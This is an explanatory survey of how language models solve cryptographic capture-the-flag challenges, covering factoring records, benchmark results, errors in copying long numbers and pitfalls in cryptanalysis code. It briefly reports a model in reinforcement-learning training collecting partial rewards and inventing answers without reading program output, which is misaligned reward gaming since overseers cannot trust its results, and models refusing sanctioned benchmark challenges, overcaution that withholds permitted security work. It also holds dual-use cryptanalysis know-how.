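Exact arithmetic guarantees that each step of a factoring method is correct, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 79-digit challenge number with msieve in 70 seconds on a six-core desktop processor. A 100-digit number took an hour and a half, and a 110-digit number took nearly 14 hours.

Better software and hardware help considerably. The same computer factored the 100-digit number in under eight minutes with cado-nfs. The program by Heinrichs and Januszewski takes less than two minutes on a consumer graphics card.

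The current public factoring record is RSA-896, the 270-digit number that Weis factored with Claude in September 2026. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, still listed it as the largest on December 1. The table compares it with other recent results.

| Number | Bits | Date | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 3, 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
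| RSA-896 | 896 | September 19, 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | not listed |

The names are confusing because some give the length in digits and others in bits. RSA-270 and RSA-896 both have 270 digits, but RSA-896 is slightly larger. Computing effort is also hard to compare across years. A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU does far more of this kind of work than a single core. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the RSA-250 calculation ran on tens of thousands of machines.

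Weis used up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days. The total of thirty GPU-years implies an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes them as idle GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the 2026 advances to adapting cado-nfs to run on GPUs, not to a new mathematical method. AI helped with the engineering, while conventional factoring software did the arithmetic.

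The same site estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit modulus would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years. The largest computing companies could do this. The modulus in the BlueHens challenge has 1,024 bits, so an attacker who overlooked the repeated modulus would have to factor it instead of running one line of Python.

One estimate for factoring a 2048-bit modulus is 35 billion times the work of RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years, which is a million years on a million GPUs. *New RSA number factored* estimates roughly ten billion times the work of RSA-260, which implies closer to 100 billion GPU-years. Both figures extrapolate from a formula that ignores practical limits such as memory, so a tenfold difference is unsurprising.

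These estimates also hold only if nobody has a much faster method. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reported on December 1 that social media claims that RSA had been broken were false. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on weaknesses in internet cryptography. In it, they also said they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

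## How much code execution raises success on cryptographic challenges

Software removes the arithmetic errors, but how many more challenges a model then solves has to be measured. The most direct experiment is in *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. It tested the same models on the same challenges with three levels of access to software.

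### Fifteen challenges with and without Python

Iordache tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1, one built for speed and one for longer reasoning, on 15 of the 150 challenges that Wang and colleagues had collected. At the lowest level of access, a model could read the challenge files but had to work in text. At the middle level, it could also run Python with its standard library. At the highest level, it had internet access and could install any package or command-line tool. The prompt forbade looking up solutions, and the logs contained no visits to sites that publish them.

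Each model attempted each challenge three times at every level, for a total of 135 runs per level. A run ended after 300 seconds or 25 steps. The models recovered the flag in 5.2% of runs with text alone, 43.0% with standard Python and 39.3% when they could install packages. The table gives counts of successful runs, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Type of challenge | Runs per level | Text only | Standard Python | Any package |
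|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (7 challenges) | 63 | 0 | 36 | 34 |
| Lattices (2) | 18 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Homemade cipher (1) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Classical ciphers (2) | 18 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Stream ciphers and hashes (3) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | 7 | 58 | 53 |

Python added 51 successful runs, and 36 of them were on RSA, where success rose from 0% to 57.1%. The number of challenges solved at least once rose from two to nine. A change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 15 challenges. But Iordache mostly chose challenges where software seemed likely to help, so the gain on a random selection would probably be smaller.

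Five of the seven successes in text came from Greek Cipher, a classical cipher that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved in all three attempts. Recognizing a letter pattern can be enough to solve such a cipher, and Python did not improve the results.

Success on the stream-cipher and hash challenges stayed at zero throughout. Iordache concludes that these challenges were beyond the models regardless of the tools, but the time limit makes this hard to confirm. The five-minute limit ended 75 of the 77 failed runs with standard Python, so the thesis mainly measures what a model can solve in that time. In the original benchmark, the limit of at least 300 seconds applied to each command, not to the whole attempt.

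### What installing packages changed

The 3.7-point drop between the two upper levels is a difference of five runs out of 135. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more about a third of the time. The average also combines three different results.

| Model | Text only | Standard Python | Any package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 40.0% | 24.4% |
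| Grok 4.1 | 4.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 4.4% | 48.9% | 53.3% |

Iordache suggests that models above some threshold of ability use packages as shortcuts, while weaker models waste effort finding and installing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 took an average of 11.2 steps to solve a challenge at the highest level, up from 9.4 with standard Python, and two of its runs crashed. Grok 4.1 Reasoning's average fell from 8.2 steps to 7.2. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is that one model lost seven runs and another gained two.

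BabyRSA-2019 was a strong exception. Success rose from one run in nine (11%) with standard Python to eight in nine (89%) when models could install sympy, a mathematics package. Its function `nextprime` returns the first prime above a given number. A program in standard Python can do the same by testing successive odd numbers. Near a 512-bit number, about one odd number in 177 is prime, and a reliable test takes a dozen or so lines. Models had exact arithmetic in both cases, so the improvement came from having ready-made code, which presumably also saved time.

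When models could install packages, their success rate rose sharply on BabyRSA-2019 but fell on the other six RSA challenges, from 35 of 54 runs with standard Python to 26 of 54.

These results provide little evidence about the value of SageMath or RsaCtfTool. Iordache mentions only sympy and numpy in successful runs, and SageMath is so large that a model would struggle to install it within 300 seconds. Iordache recommends installing tools in advance when a task needs specialized software, which avoids this problem.

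### Exact arithmetic or any program at all

Besides multiplying long numbers correctly, Python lets a model try thousands of keys in a loop or run a half-finished attack to see where it fails. To measure the effect of exact arithmetic alone, an experiment would need another level of access, with a calculator for products, modular powers, inverses and greatest common divisors but no way to write programs. Iordache's thesis does not include this level.

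The difference matters because some attacks need only the calculator. A model could carry out the common-modulus attack on the BlueHens challenge with a few calculator entries. Each try in Fermat's method is also a simple calculation, but the model needs a program if the method takes a million tries.

The types of challenge roughly indicate the split in the Delft results. RSA accounts for 36 of the 51 additional runs (71%), and almost any RSA attack on numbers of realistic length needs exact arithmetic. A calculator might not have been enough for all 36, however, because some of the attacks may also have needed a search.

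Long integers explain less of the gain in another comparison. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) tested five models on 50 challenges generated by their program, Random-Crypto. The program picks a type of cipher, encrypts a random flag with a random key, and adds a short story written by a language model. They counted a challenge as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

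| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 10% |

o3 solved 46 of the 50 challenges with Python, 30 more than without it. But of the 48 challenge types the paper lists, 21 are classical ciphers or simple encodings such as Morse code, and only 11 involve RSA, elliptic curves or digital signatures. If the test contained about one challenge of each type, arithmetic on long integers explains less than half of the gain.

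Many of the other challenge types require a search. One uses a random number generator seeded with the current time. If the attacker knows the day, there are only 86,400 possible seeds, one for each second, and a program can quickly try them all. A model working in text could not get through the list, even though each try involves only short numbers.

The comparison overstates the effect of Python for o3, because the models could write up to 8,192 tokens with Python but only 4,096 without it. Muzsai and colleagues report that the lower limit cut off much of o3's reasoning.

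A search can also be too large to complete. One agent tried to list every six-character string, which exhausted the memory and crashed the environment. There are about 735 billion such strings, counting only the 95 printable characters.

### Training a model to use Python

The small gains of the Llama models suggest that a model also has to learn how to use Python. Muzsai and colleagues trained the smallest of them, Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned high scores. At each of about 250 steps, the model made eight attempts at each of four challenges, with up to four calls to Python per attempt. The training method compared the eight attempts at each challenge with one another.

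A correct flag earned 1 point. The model could also earn 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a correctly written request to run code and 0.1 for putting its answer in the right format. The researchers used only easy challenges for training. On harder ones, the model found the flag so rarely that it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead, which add up to 0.8.

At first, the model often wrote a working program but made up an answer without waiting for the output, so the researchers penalized this. During training, the share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, with most of the improvement in the first 30 steps. The share of attempts that found the flag rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%.

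After training, the models solved 88% to 90% of the test challenges at least once in eight attempts, depending on whether their training had included hints. This measure overstates how dependable they are, because a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The trained models solved only 14% to 24% of the challenges in at least five of the eight attempts.

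The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper's tables imply a starting score of 10% while its introduction gives 35%. The 35% may be the fairer starting point, since the final scores are for easy challenges and the 10% appears to be for challenges of every difficulty. Even from 35%, the score more than doubled. The model could run Python both before and after, so the gain came from using Python better.

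This skill carried over less to other tests. On 120 challenges from picoCTF, a student contest that covers several areas of security, two of the three trained versions improved by 11 points to 18%, and the third improved by one point. On AICrypto's multiple-choice questions, the best version's score rose from 4% to 19%. But eight random guesses at a question with eight options would include the right answer 66% of the time. Scores this low probably mean the model often failed to give a usable answer, so the rise is weak evidence that it learned any cryptography.

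### AICrypto and the best human players

In their main test, Wang and colleagues tried 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on all 150 challenges, with Python, SageMath and yafu already installed. A challenge counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In 68 challenges, a helper script loaded the long numbers and other data so the model didn't have to copy them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 84 challenges, or 56.0%.

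Human experts scored 81.2%, but this figure covers only the 100 challenges for which Wang and colleagues could find scoreboards from the original contests. It averages the success rates of the top ten entrants in each contest, which sets a very high standard.

The table shows the results by type for o3 at its high reasoning setting, which solved 54.0% overall.

| Type of challenge | Number | o3 | Top ten entrants |
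|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 33 | 75.8% | 97.6% |
| Homemade ciphers | 12 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Discrete logarithms | 10 | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| Block ciphers, random numbers, hashes | 31 | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Classical ciphers | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Elliptic curves | 13 | 30.8% | 57.0% |
| Lattices | 24 | 20.8% | 65.7% |
| Other | 18 | 50.0% | 88.8% |

The models did well on familiar RSA flaws such as a repeated modulus. They did badly on lattice problems, even though SageMath reduces a lattice with a single command. The solver first has to choose the input vectors, which takes mathematical insight that the software doesn't supply.

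In one discrete-logarithm challenge, o3 confused arithmetic mod p with arithmetic mod p − 1. The two are easy to mix up because powers mod a prime p repeat every p − 1 steps. For example, 3^8 mod 7 equals 3^2 mod 7, which is 2, because 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6. Reducing the exponent mod 7 instead gives 3^1 = 3, and Python would run either calculation without raising an error.

In an RSA challenge, the planted weakness was a relationship between the ciphertexts. OpenAI's o1 never examined how they were related and kept trying standard ways of factoring the modulus, while GPT-4.1 resorted to brute force.

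Wang and colleagues also checked whether models had memorized published solutions. Official solutions were online for 85 of the challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of these and 68% of the other 65, and no model did better on the challenges with published solutions. This is evidence against memorization, but it is not conclusive, because organizers may be more likely to publish solutions to their hardest challenges.

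### Scores in 2026

More recent results use other sets of challenges, so they can't show exactly how much of the 25-point gap remains. The closest comparison is *KryptoPilot* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which reports separate cryptography results for an agent built around GPT-5.1. The agent solved 26 of 33 cryptographic challenges (79%) in six live contests held in 2025, and was the first entrant to solve several of them. That is close to the 81.2% for human experts, though contests vary widely in difficulty. The agent solved every cryptographic challenge in four of the contests but only two of six at HITCON.

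The same agent solved 29 (56%) of 52 older challenges from 2017 to 2023, and a version that ran several lines of reasoning in parallel solved 31. The agent could search the web for research papers, with published solutions filtered out. Without web search, it solved 26.

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on nine difficult challenges. It found the right attack for two unaided, and for all nine when given the full research paper describing the technique.

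Another set of challenges, Cybench, covers several areas of security. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models a command line and Python and spent at most $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges on average over three attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2%.

The paper doesn't report a separate score for cryptography, but its figures imply a minimum for GPT-5.5. The model failed in seven of 117 runs, and Kassianik and colleagues classed all seven as refusals, so it apparently succeeded in every run it agreed to attempt. Wang and colleagues count 16 cryptographic challenges in Cybench, which would make 48 runs at three per challenge. Even if all seven failures were among those runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 85% of them.

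Two newer models scored far worse because they refused the challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs and Claude Fable 5 in all of them. Their scores reflect the companies' safeguards rather than the models' ability to break ciphers.

The way researchers run the model also affects its success rate. *CT0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 Cybench challenges (82%) with three attempts at each. It also reports that the best score rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years.

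Cybench dates from 2024, so newer models may have seen solutions to its challenges in training. *CTFusion* (2026) compared an older set of challenges with live contests and found that the older set substantially inflated success rates. It tested models such as GPT-4.1, which did especially poorly on cryptography in both settings, so the inflation may differ for current models.

Results in live contests have nevertheless improved rapidly. In a 2025 contest with 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks, four of seven AI agents solved 19, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a San Francisco contest where only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025. A year later, 16 teams solved every challenge. Those were human teams, many presumably using AI, and the contest was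 not limited to cryptography.

The gap has probably closed for easy and medium challenges. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, reach a similar conclusion from watching and playing in contests. They report that agents can now exploit common RSA flaws, including with Wiener's attack, and common misuses of other ciphers from start to finish. In their experience, models still fail on advanced lattice problems, unfamiliar mathematical constructions and isogenies (maps between elliptic curves).

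Macaulay and colleagues attribute this to models recombining patterns from their training data and being unable to produce new mathematics. That explanation looks too strong. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 took 35 minutes to break a custom cipher by combining polynomial algebra with statistics, in a challenge that only 32 of 368 human teams solved. The strongest models of mid-2026 also broke 65% to 86% of the ciphers in the easiest part of *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which draws its ciphers from research instead of contests.

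## Copying large numbers into and out of programs

Exact software gives the right answer only if it receives the right numbers. A model that writes a program containing a 617-digit RSA modulus has to type every digit, and it has to do the same when it reports a long result. It can get a digit wrong in either case.

### The chance of an exact copy

One miscopied digit can hide a factor shared by two keys. The moduli 187 and 209 share the prime 11, but if a model types 219 instead of 209, Python returns a gcd of 1. That result is correct for the numbers in the program, but it makes the two keys appear to have no common factor.

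The formula for independent carry errors also applies to copying. If a model miscopies each token independently with probability ε, it copies T tokens exactly with probability (1 − ε)^T. The table uses two illustrative error rates.

| Text to copy | Tokens | One error per 1,000 tokens | One error per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 617-digit modulus, three digits per token | 206 | 81% | 98% |
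| The same modulus, one digit per token | 617 | 54% | 94% |
| Modulus and both ciphertexts of the BlueHens challenge | about 309 | 73% | 97% |
| 624 outputs of the Mersenne Twister | about 3,000 | 5% | 74% |

The last row is a realistic case, because predicting that generator takes 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs. The second row may be too pessimistic, since a single digit is probably easier to copy than a group of three.

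Trial division catches many miscopied moduli. A genuine RSA modulus has no small prime factors, but about 70% of numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are divisible by a prime below 100, so a small factor is a reason to compare the number with the original before reporting that the key is weak.

### A hundred numbers and three hundred

In the most direct measurement, *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, January 2026) gave 11 open-weight models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers to copy into Python code. Each number had 28 digits, eight before the decimal point and 20 after it. In one version of the task, the program only had to declare a separate variable for each number. In the other, it also had to add the numbers up.

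Each model made about 100 attempts at each version and length. The researchers counted a number as copied if its exact string appeared anywhere in the output. This check requires every digit to match but ignores the order of the numbers, so it would miss two swapped entries in a matrix.

| Model | 100 numbers: perfect attempts | 300 numbers: average share copied | 500 numbers: average share copied |
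|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 73.9% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 94.5% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 23.2% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0% | 13.4% | 4.8% |

The other five models also never copied 100 numbers perfectly. No model copied a list of 300 or 500 numbers perfectly in about 4,400 attempts. Model size did not reliably predict accuracy, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama did better on short lists than the 70-billion-parameter one.

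In the short lists, gpt-oss-120b copied about 20,000 numbers without an error, or roughly 220,000 tokens at three digits per token. If errors are independent, its true error rate is unlikely to be above one in 73,000 tokens, so it should copy a 617-digit modulus exactly at least 99.7% of the time. A modulus has as many digits as 22 of these numbers, so copying one is well within the range of the best models in the test.

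The same error rate would give a perfect list of 300 numbers at least 95% of the time, yet gpt-oss-120b never produced one, so small independent errors cannot explain the collapse. An output limit may explain part of it. The model's best attempts contained 269 numbers from the list of 300 and 271 from the list of 500, while gpt-oss-20b's contained 265 and 259. These similar maximums suggest that the models reached an output limit at about the same point. Haque and colleagues considered this explanation but could not confirm it because they had not analyzed the raw outputs.

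In 45% of attempts at 300 numbers and 57% of attempts at 500, the output contained none of the numbers, so a limit on length would not explain every failure. Even gpt-oss-20b, which typically copied 214 of 300, copied none in a quarter of its attempts. Whatever the cause, when one of these models typed a long table or matrix into a program, the copy was almost certain to be incomplete.

### Losing the place in repeated patterns

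Newer models copy long random strings much better. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often failed on long runs of the same letter. Given 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing.

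*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar weakness with numbers. It tested whether five frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. The values had two decimal places and repeated every two to ten entries, as readings from a vibrating object might. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer. In another test, using strings of 1,000 letters, three of the models did worse when more of a repeating pattern was intact.

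The proposed explanation is that models find their place partly by matching the last few tokens they wrote with the same tokens in the original, then copying whatever comes next. This works if those tokens occur only once in the original. If they occur many times, the model has to track its position instead, which it does less reliably. Attention maps from a small trained model showed a mixture of the two methods, but nobody has confirmed that the frontier models use the same mechanism.

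An RSA modulus suits the matching method because its digits look random. With three digits per token, a 617-digit modulus has about 21 pairs of places that follow the same token, but only about one modulus in 50 has a pair that follows the same two-token sequence.

Other cryptographic data is harder to copy because it is repetitive. Matrices for lattice reduction often consist mostly of zeros. Raising a typical 2048-bit RSA signature to the public exponent gives a padded number that contains 404 consecutive f's in hexadecimal. If a model writes 403 or 405 of them, the digits on one side of the run shift by one place.

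Language models can also make errors when copying long sequences into a tool call. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), two models copied sequences of repeated items exactly up to a few hundred items but made errors on longer ones.

Labeling each token's position by line and column may help future models copy long strings. Wen and colleagues trained a small model with these labels, which give a copy on the next line the same column numbers as the original. After fine-tuning on strings of up to about 1,000 tokens, it copied 92% of strings of about 4,000 tokens. An otherwise identical model with standard position labels copied none.

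### Copying the answer back

The model also has to copy the program's result into its reply. In the Google study of addition, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It was far more accurate than the models working in text. Bie and colleagues say its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the answer that Python had returned.

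The plots show accuracy but not how many errors came from each cause. The longest sums had only 101 digits, or about 101 tokens for Gemini 2.5. At one error per 1,000 tokens, about 10% of answers that long would contain a mistake. An RSA private exponent has about six times as many digits.

Both kinds of error can be hard to see in the reply alone, because a miscopied sum looks like a correct one. A log of the tool calls shows whether the model ran a program, and a simple text comparison shows whether the reply matches the program's output.

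### Numbers that change outside the model

Sometimes other software changes a number that the model typed correctly. The most obvious case is when an agent system truncates long outputs, as many do to save space in the model's context. In AICrypto, Wang and colleagues cut any output beyond 4,096 characters and marked the omission. That limit leaves room for only six 617-digit numbers. A model that sees only the first and last few digits of a modulus cannot work out the rest.

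Other software cuts text without warning. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) traces what happens to a command between the model and the program that runs it. On Windows, Git Bash, a common command-line program, cuts a quoted argument after 8,186 characters. A command containing 14 moduli of 617 digits would exceed that limit.

Git Bash also turns pairs of backslashes into single ones, which can damage encrypted data. Python writes a backslash byte as two backslashes, so `b'\\n'` stands for two bytes, a backslash and the letter n. If one backslash disappears, this becomes `b'\n'`, a single line-break byte. The ciphertext is then one byte shorter and decrypts to something else.

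Yang and colleagues checked 47,828 commands from real work sessions on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong command ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time. The usual log records the command the model sent but not the one that arrived, so these changes are easy to blame on the model. A method that relied on such logs attributed 95.1% of failures to the model, although the software in between had caused more than half of them.

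Large integers can also change without warning when a program reads them from JSON, a text format that programs often use to exchange data. Some programs store every number they read as a 64-bit floating-point value, which has 53 binary digits of precision. Such a value can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (9,007,199,254,740,992), but only even numbers just above that. JavaScript therefore reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992.

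Cryptographic numbers lose many more digits. A 1,024-bit modulus keeps its first 53 bits or so, about 16 decimal digits, and zeros replace the other 971 bits. A 617-digit modulus exceeds the largest value a JavaScript number can hold, about 1.8 × 10^308, so JavaScript turns it into "Infinity". Putting the number in quotation marks prevents both errors, because the program then treats it as text. Python's built-in JSON reader keeps whole numbers exact, so a file can work in Python but lose digits in another program.

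Recent versions of Python also have a limit, but exceeding it raises an error instead of changing the number. By default, they don't convert integers of more than 4,300 decimal digits to or from text, because the conversion is slow and attackers could use it to tie up a server.

The limit doesn't affect calculation. A program can multiply seven 2048-bit moduli, giving a product of more than 4,300 digits, and compute the product's gcd with another modulus. It fails only if it tries to print the product in decimal. Printing in hexadecimal or raising the limit with `sys.set_int_max_str_digits` avoids the error.

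### Letting programs read and write the files

The best remedy is to keep long numbers out of the model's text. If a challenge supplies a file called output.txt, the model can write a program that reads the modulus and ciphertexts from the file and carries out the attack, so that it types the file's name instead of the numbers.

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) describes the same choice in programming terms. A program can pass data by copy, which writes all of it into the model's prompt, or by reference, which gives the model a label only a few digits long, whatever the size of the data. In a test with large networks of linked items, a system that used references could answer questions when the data was too big to copy.

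The helper scripts in AICrypto work this way. For the BlueHens challenge, the script contains n, both exponents and both ciphertexts in full. The model starts its program with `from helper import *` and can then write `n` or `c1` wherever it needs the number. Of the 68 scripts, 48 are for Python and 20 for SageMath. Nearly all are for challenges that come with complete files. When a challenge has a running server, the model's program can usually receive the numbers directly from it.

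Programs can also output results to files. Wang and colleagues had models save the flag in flag.txt, and the test system compared that file with the correct answer. A program could write the flag there itself, so the model didn't have to copy even the last 22 characters of the BlueHens solution. This makes AICrypto a better test of cryptanalysis, but its scores are weak evidence of how a model would do if a user pasted a modulus into a chat.

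In a chat, the model may have to type the number once. It can immediately save the number to a file for every later program to read, which avoids the risk of an error each time it retypes the number. Haque and colleagues recommend checking the length of a list and a checksum, a short value calculated from all the digits. The expected checksum has to come from a program that read the original data, because a checksum calculated from the model's copy would match that copy even if the copy were wrong.

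Files can also help prevent command-line software from altering text. Yang and colleagues' repair for Claude Code puts the command in a file for Git Bash to read, which bypasses the step that cuts long arguments and removes backslashes. Across the systems in their benchmark, their repairs recovered 79.2% of the failures in which software had altered a command.

But a model can still use the wrong file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions with a program that simulates water chemistry. When the program's report arrived as a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually read another file they had told the program to create, which listed the same values with more digits. They then often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, so 2.75065 became 2.750 when the correct answer was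 2.751.

To isolate the effect, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a simulation and continued from the same point in two ways. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report in its context and 61.8% with the report in a file. Telling it to round correctly did not help, but telling it which file to trust did. GPT-5.2 then always opened the report, and it answered correctly about 99% of the time when it had seen the right value.

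A long attack can leave several files behind, including results from failed attempts. Rounding is rarely a problem in cryptanalysis, but a program could read an old value of p from one of these files and use it exactly as written, so the instructions should name the current file.

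## Errors in writing, running and checking tool calls

A program can print a wrong answer even when it contains the correct RSA modulus. After choosing an attack, a model has to turn the mathematics into code. The code must call functions that exist, use software that is installed and finish within a time limit, and the model must then interpret the output. Some errors stop the program with a message that roughly identifies the problem, while others let it run normally but calculate something other than what was intended.

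### From a correct method to a wrong program

For the small RSA key with n = 187 and e = 7, a model might correctly explain that the private exponent is the inverse of 7 mod φ, where φ = 160, but then write `pow(7, -1, n)`, which inverts 7 mod 187. Python returns 107 rather than 23 and reports no error, because 7 has an inverse under both moduli. Decrypting the ciphertext 44 with the exponent 107 gives 88 instead of 22.

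In *How Do Humans Write Code?*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) use the term "code translation error" for cases where a model solves a problem correctly in words but writes a program that does something else. They found such errors in GPT-4 and the Llama models, and larger models made them too. One of their examples asks only for the price of three apples at three dollars each. They suggest the cause is that training data contains much more ordinary text than code.

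The remedy was to train models to write out the full reasoning before the program. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.0% accuracy on eight sets of math problems, compared with 60.3% when trained on the programs alone. Current reasoning models already write a lot before coding, so they probably make this mistake less often, but the test used old, small models and can't confirm that.

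### Crashes on the first run

*Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?* (Voet, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on 74 AICrypto challenges that come with complete files. In the simplest setup, the model looked through the files, then wrote one program and ran it once. It solved 22 challenges (29.7%). The table lists the 33 code errors Voet counted in this setup, with the usual meaning of each.

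| Error | Count | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ValueError | 9 | A value that the function can't use, such as a number with no inverse |
| TypeError | 7 | An operation on the wrong kind of object, such as adding text to a number |
| NameError | 6 | A variable or function that the program never defined |
| AttributeError | 5 | A method that the object doesn't have |
| SageMath method error | 3 | A SageMath method that doesn't exist |
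| KeyError | 2 | A missing entry in a lookup table |
| ImportError | 1 | A package or function that Python can't load |

Voet attributes 63.6% of runs to engineering failures in one passage and 63.6% of errors in another. The counts fit the share of errors, since 21 of the 33 errors were type, name, attribute or SageMath errors. If each error ended a different run, crashes account for a similar share of failed runs (33 of 52, or 63%). The other 19 programs presumably ran without crashing but didn't find the flag, or ran out of time.

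SageMath's conventions cause some of these errors. According to SageMath's *FAQ*, the software converts every whole number typed into a program to its own integer type, which the numerical packages NumPy and SciPy don't always accept. Writing `int(15)` instead of `15` avoids the resulting type error. Another error is typing `f(a) = b` instead of `f(a) == b`. SageMath reports an error but also deletes the old value of `a`. In an interactive session like the one Voet's agents used, a later line that needs `a` can then fail because of the earlier mistake.

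### Symbols with more than one meaning

The same short expression can run without an error in Python, SageMath and z3 and give three different results, which is harder to notice than a crash. The z3 column in the table shows results for 8-bit values.

| Expression | Python | SageMath | z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `22 ^ 7` | 17 | 2,494,357,888 | 17 |
| `7 / 2` | 3.5 | the fraction 7/2 | 3 |
| `200 >> 1` | 100 | 100 | 228 |
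| `200 < 100` | false | false | true |
| `200 % 7` | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In SageMath, `^` means "to the power of", but in Python it means XOR, and powers use `**`. SageMath handles the difference by rewriting a program before running it, but only if the file ends in `.sage`. In a Python file that imports SageMath as a library, `^` still means XOR. The line `22^7 % 187` therefore gives 44, the correct encryption of the message 22, in a `.sage` file, but 17 in a Python file.

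The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because many challenges supply a Python program that uses `^` for XOR. In SageMath, `^` means exponentiation and `^^` means XOR. If a model pastes `85 ^ 68`, the XOR of two character codes, into a SageMath file, it gets a 132-digit number instead of 17.

z3's differences come from negative numbers. Eight bits can represent the numbers 0 to 255, or they can represent −128 to 127, with the top half of the range standing for negative values. The bits 11001000 mean 200 under the first convention (unsigned) and −56 under the second (signed). Z3's *BitVecRef Class Reference* states that `<`, `>`, `/` and `%` use the signed convention. Most ciphers use the unsigned one, for which z3 has separate functions: `ULT` and `UGT` for comparison, `UDiv` for division and `URem` for remainders.

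This can make a solvable problem look impossible. For example, if the flag contains only standard characters, whose codes are below 128, a model might add the condition `c < 128` for an 8-bit unknown c. Under the signed convention, 128 is stored as −128, the lowest possible value, so no c meets the condition and z3 finds no solution.

The right shift has a similar problem. Ciphers usually fill the gap on the left with zeros, but z3's `>>` fills it with copies of the top bit. In an example from z3's documentation, shifting the 3-bit number 4 (100 in binary) right by one place gives 6 (110) with `>>` and 2 (010) with the function `LShR`.

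In the earlier 4-bit example, the program computed x XOR (x shifted right by one) and the result was 1011, so x was 1101. If the model writes the shift as `>>`, z3 combines the top bit of x with a copy of itself, which always gives 0. The result can then never begin with 1, so z3 returns "unsat" for 1011. For a result of 0110, z3 finds two values, the correct 0100 and the incorrect 1011, and may return either. The Mersenne Twister's output also depends on right shifts, so this mistake can cause an otherwise correct attack on it to fail.

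### Approximate roots of long integers

Python's integer arithmetic is exact, but a single operator in a model's code can make the result approximate. For the cube-root attack on a short message, the obvious code is `c ** (1/3)`, which uses floating-point numbers. These keep only about 16 digits, as Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains. Even `64 ** (1/3)` gives 3.9999999999999996, which `int()` truncates to 3.

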